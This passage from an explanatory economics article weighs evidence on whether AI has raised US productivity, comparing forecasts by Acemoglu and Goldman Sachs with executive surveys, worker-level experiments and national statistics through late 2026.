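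By 2024, the latest year with a detailed breakdown, the data-centre boom had hardly affected capital's contribution to productivity growth. Information-processing equipment, which includes servers, added only 0.1 percentage points to growth in output per hour that year, compared with 0.5 points a year in the 1990s. The stock of computers, adjusted for price and quality, grew by 5.0 per cent in 2024, compared with 28.6 per cent a year in the 1990s. Most of the spending on AI came after 2024, and computers no longer get cheaper as quickly as they did in the 1990s. The bureau's first estimate for 2025 uses 6 broad types of capital instead of 90, so the contribution of AI servers that year is not yet known.

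### How a building boom can raise output per hour

Suppose 100 million people produce $10 trillion a year, or $100,000 each. Companies then build data centres that employ 50,000 people and sell $100 billion of computing a year to foreign customers. Output per worker rises to about $100,950, a gain of nearly 1 per cent, although nobody else works differently. If the buildings and servers cost their owners $100 billion a year in depreciation and returns to investors, statisticians attribute the gain to capital, and total factor productivity (TFP) hardly changes.

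If the same data centres stood empty, output per worker would stay the same. The bureau would still count the servers as capital, because it includes all the equipment companies own, whether or not they use it, so TFP would fall by about 1 per cent. Output per hour can therefore overstate what AI has done for the businesses that use it, while TFP can understate it while companies are filling new buildings.

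This probably does not explain the weak TFP figure for 2025. Total capital grew by 2.7 per cent that year, the same as in 2024, so there was no sudden increase in unused equipment.

AI companies also affect average productivity directly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve Board economists, notes that firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A company with large sales and few staff raises average output per hour as it grows, regardless of how much its customers gain from the product.

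### The forecasts and their assumptions

In one of the best-known high forecasts, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in US output per hour for ten years. Daron Acemoglu made the lowest forecast in 2024, estimating that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over the whole ten years. He asked a similar question but used very different inputs.

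Acemoglu used a result known as Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, TFP rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

Acemoglu estimated that about 20 per cent of work, measured by its value, was exposed to AI. He expected companies to find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. In experiments, AI had cut the labour needed for a task by about 27 per cent on average. Because labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks he expected to be automated, their total cost would fall by 14.4 per cent.

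Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could automate about a quarter of current work and that most displaced workers would find other jobs. Comparing the two forecasts requires converting Acemoglu's TFP figure into output per hour. Companies also invest more when TFP rises, so with labour receiving about 60 per cent of income, a 0.66 per cent rise in TFP eventually raises output per hour by about 1.1 per cent. Goldman's 1.5 points a year compound to about 16 per cent over ten years, roughly 15 times as much.

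Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much work companies will hand to AI, and less of it from how well AI does the work. If Acemoglu's formula used a task share of 25 per cent instead of 4.6, TFP would rise by 3.6 per cent and output per hour by about 6 per cent. To reach Goldman's figure, the saving on each task would then have to be about 38 per cent instead of 14.4.

Later estimates fall between the two. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that Misch and colleagues applied Acemoglu's method to Europe in 2025 and found a TFP gain of about 1.1 per cent over five years. The yearly gain is more than three times Acemoglu's.

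Acemoglu's inputs also reflect the AI tools of 2022 and 2023, mostly assistants that drafted text or suggested code. Companies now also use agents, which should raise both the share of tasks that AI can do and the savings on each task. Goldman's forecast is harder to test because its ten-year period starts only after most businesses have adopted the technology.

### How much businesses use AI

In the US Census Bureau's survey, 18 per cent of businesses used AI at the end of 2025. By December 2026 the figure had reached about a quarter, according to survey results reported in Fortune. Other surveys give much higher figures. According to TechInformed's summary of a Federal Reserve note, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

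These figures can all be right because most firms are small and most people work for large ones. In a hypothetical economy, 900 firms have 5 employees each and 100 have 500 each. If 100 of the small firms and 80 of the large ones use AI, only 18 per cent of firms have adopted it, but they employ 74 per cent of workers. The Fed note also points to differences in the wording of the questions and in how much use counts as adoption. People may also overstate their use because they think AI sounds modern.

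Hours of use are a better guide to productivity than the number of adopters. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, working with central banks that already ran panels of firms. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 per cent did not use it. American employees reported using it for about 1.8 hours a week.

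In a 40-hour week, 1.8 hours is 4.5 per cent of working time. If AI made those hours 25 per cent more productive, output per hour would rise by about 1.1 per cent. The 4.5 per cent is close to the share of tasks that Acemoglu expected AI to affect after ten years. The two measures differ, since people can use AI on a task without saving money. But employees reached this level in about three years and use is still growing, so on this evidence Acemoglu's task share looks too low.

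Spending is also modest outside the technology industry. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm expected to spend $300,000. More than half of the money went on subscriptions, services and training.

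### What executives say AI has done

The two surveys of executives give the most direct evidence on what AI has done for ordinary firms.

| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | 734 US finance executives |
| Question | AI's effect on sales per employee | AI's effects on revenue and on staff numbers |
| Effect so far | +0.29% over three years | +0.6% in 2025 |
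| Effect expected | +1.4% over the next three years (US: about +2.3%) | +1.8% in 2026 |

In the four-country survey, 89 per cent of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over three years. US executives reported an average gain of between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. American output per hour grew by about 7.7 per cent between 2022 and 2025, so AI would account for at most about 4 per cent of that growth.

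The American finance executives reported a gain about six times as large per year. Part of the difference may come from the questions. Yotzov and colleagues asked for one overall effect and offered five answers, two of them positive. Baslandze and colleagues asked about revenue and employment separately and then subtracted one from the other. They also dropped respondents who answered "not sure", which would raise the average if many of those firms had seen no effect.

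The larger figure may overstate the gain to the economy as a whole. Firms that invested in AI to improve products or reach customers reported the biggest gains, while those that invested to cut labour costs saw no clear gain. If a shop uses AI to win customers from a rival, its revenue per employee rises and the rival's falls, so the country gains little. The survey also measures revenue before subtracting what firms pay for AI subscriptions.

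The executives' forecast for 2026, weighted to represent the whole economy, implies that AI would raise productivity by 1.9 per cent. Output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter, so everything other than AI would have contributed only about 0.5 points, a third of average annual growth in 2007–19. Either the gains were smaller than forecast or many of them came at the expense of other firms.

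The evidence on profits is similar. In the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 per cent of companies saw any effect of AI on operating profit, little changed from the year before (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Meanwhile, the share of organisations with more than $1 billion of revenue that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

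In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma found no measurable link between management's optimism about AI and productivity. Companies mention AI more often when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but AI's effect on productivity is not yet clear in national data.

### What studies of workers found

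Researchers who measure individual workers find much larger effects. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of a software company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the three economists could compare staff who had it with those still waiting. Among about 5,000 workers, those with the assistant solved about 15 per cent more customer problems per hour. New and less skilled staff gained about 30 per cent, and the most experienced gained little.

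Programmers have also seen gains. Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, that randomly assigned access to an AI coding assistant among nearly 5,000 developers. Those with access completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the true effect could plausibly be between about 5 and 45 per cent. Each task was a change to a program rather than a finished product, so the company's output may rise by less.

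Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found much smaller gains when they looked at whole jobs. They linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official pay records. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3 per cent of their time on average. Neither their earnings nor their recorded hours had changed noticeably by 2024, and the data rule out average effects above about 1 per cent.

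The results differ partly because the experiments tested AI on work it does well. A customer-support agent spends most of the day on one kind of task, while an office manager may use AI for an hour a week and spend the rest in meetings. Output also depends on how people use the time they save. If a worker finishes a report an hour early and has no other work to do, the company produces no more than before.

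All three studies used tools that were available by 2024, and later models can do more of the job. A programmer who hands a whole day's work to an agent could gain far more than one whose assistant completes lines of code. But larger gains on the same narrow set of tasks would still raise national productivity only a little, because programming is a small part of the economy.

### The case that the gains are real but hidden or late

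In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth rose sharply about eight years later. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips and then climbs as firms reorganise around a new technology.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million a year. AI then helps each person produce 3 per cent more, but 4 of them spend the year rebuilding the firm's procedures instead of serving customers. Output is $9.89 million, and output per worker appears to fall by 1.1 per cent. The next year the 4 return to their usual work, output reaches $10.3 million, and productivity appears to rise by 4.2 per cent. The firm's true gain was 3 per cent throughout, but statisticians did not count the new procedures as output.

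A little time spent learning and experimenting can hide a large productivity gain. If every worker spent an extra 24 minutes of a 40-hour week this way, measured output per hour would be 1 per cent lower. But if that time then stayed constant, it would reduce growth only in the first year. To hide another full point of growth the next year, workers would have to add another 24 minutes a week.

The survey by Baslandze and colleagues offers some support for a delay. Finance executives believed that AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by about 1.7 per cent at small firms and 2.1 per cent at large ones, about three times the gain implied by their revenue and staff numbers. They expected similar gains in revenue per worker in 2026. The researchers think firms see faster and better work some time before customers pay for it. But both sets of figures are opinions, and executives who have just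 bought a technology have reason to think well of it.

Some gains may never appear in the statistics. Nearly a third of the organisations McKinsey surveyed had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI. Government statisticians value software that a firm writes for itself at the cost of writing it. If a company spends $50,000 building a program it would have bought for $200,000, it has the same tool, but recorded investment is $150,000 lower unless the price index captures the saving. GDP also leaves out the value people get from free chatbots, and few households pay for AI, so most of its value to them is not counted.

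These gaps explain slow growth only if they are getting bigger. Free search engines and in-house software already existed in the 2010s, so statisticians were missing some output then too. Free services also mostly benefit people at home, where saving time on a task such as a tax return does not make a business more productive.

Productivity gains from AI may arrive sooner than those from computers did, because firms can rent AI instead of buying machines. In the 1990s, about half the gain in output per hour came from computer equipment and software and about half from total factor productivity. Baslandze and colleagues found that capital explains only about 15 per cent of the gain expected from AI at the typical firm. A few technology companies own the expensive hardware. A firm that pays by the month can start using AI in a week, but it still has to change how its staff work, which was the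 slowest part of adopting computers.

### The case that the gains are small

Productivity growth picked up before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while businesses still had little AI to use. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures imply that output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 2020 to 2022, already faster than the 1.5 per cent of 2007–19, although the pandemic makes those three years hard to interpret. Growth was about 2.5 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, but part of that was a recovery from a 1.6 per cent fall in 2022.

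Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. One possible cause is the increase in new companies. Yotzov and colleagues note that Americans have started businesses at a much higher rate since 2021 than before the pandemic, and young firms often bring in new methods.

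Consumer spending may also explain the latest rise in productivity. It grew strongly in the third quarter, and businesses served the extra customers without adding hours, which raises output per hour even if their methods have not improved.

The lack of a clear effect in the national figures can cast doubt on the idea that AI is already adding 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, but not on a modest gain. TFP growth went from 3.9 per cent in 2021 to −1.1 per cent in 2022 and 1.6 per cent in 2023 for reasons that had little to do with AI. An effect of 0.3 or even 0.5 points a year would be hard to find among swings of that size.

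### What each side expects next

The forecasts become easier to compare as yearly additions to growth in US output per hour.

| Source | Added to growth each year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US executives, effect so far (Yotzov and colleagues) | 0.1 points | Past three years |
| Acemoglu, converted from TFP | 0.1 points | Ten years |
| US executives, expected (Yotzov and colleagues) | About 0.75 points | Next three years |
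| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | Ten years after wide adoption |
| US finance executives, expected (Baslandze and colleagues) | 1.8 points | 2026 |

The productivity gains firms have reported so far match the pace Acemoglu estimated. The same executives expect gains about seven times as fast over the next three years, which is half of what Goldman Sachs forecast. There is some reason to take their expectations seriously, because Yotzov and colleagues found that the panels' past forecasts of sales and employment a year ahead closely matched what happened. But firms forecast their sales every year, and few have had to predict the effect of a technology like this.

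British executives raised their forecast of AI's productivity gain over three years from 1.5 per cent in early 2025 to 1.9 per cent by the following winter. They also expect to employ fewer people. That would raise sales per employee, but it would add to national output only if the workers they no longer need find jobs elsewhere.

Nicholas Bloom, Steven Davis and their colleagues on the four-country survey say the expected gains would be a sizeable improvement on a long period of weak growth in rich countries. John Graham of Duke University and his colleagues on the finance survey interpret their 2025 results as an early stage, with revenue to follow. Acemoglu's forecast implies only about 0.3 per cent more output per hour over three years, which leaves little room for such gains. Carollo and colleagues assess only the effect so far, but they say AI has the marks of a technology that raises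 productivity for many years, because it is spreading widely, still improving and leading to further inventions.

If the executives are right, AI should add about three-quarters of a percentage point to yearly productivity growth by 2028. Growth of 2.4 per cent would not prove them right, because the average since the end of 2019 has been 2.3 per cent with little help from AI. Sustained growth of about 3 per cent would be much stronger evidence, especially if TFP also rose and the gains appeared in industries that use AI, not only in those that sell it. The bureau will publish its first estimate for the fourth quarter on 4 February 2027, which will show whether hours worked have started to catch up with the third quarter's output.
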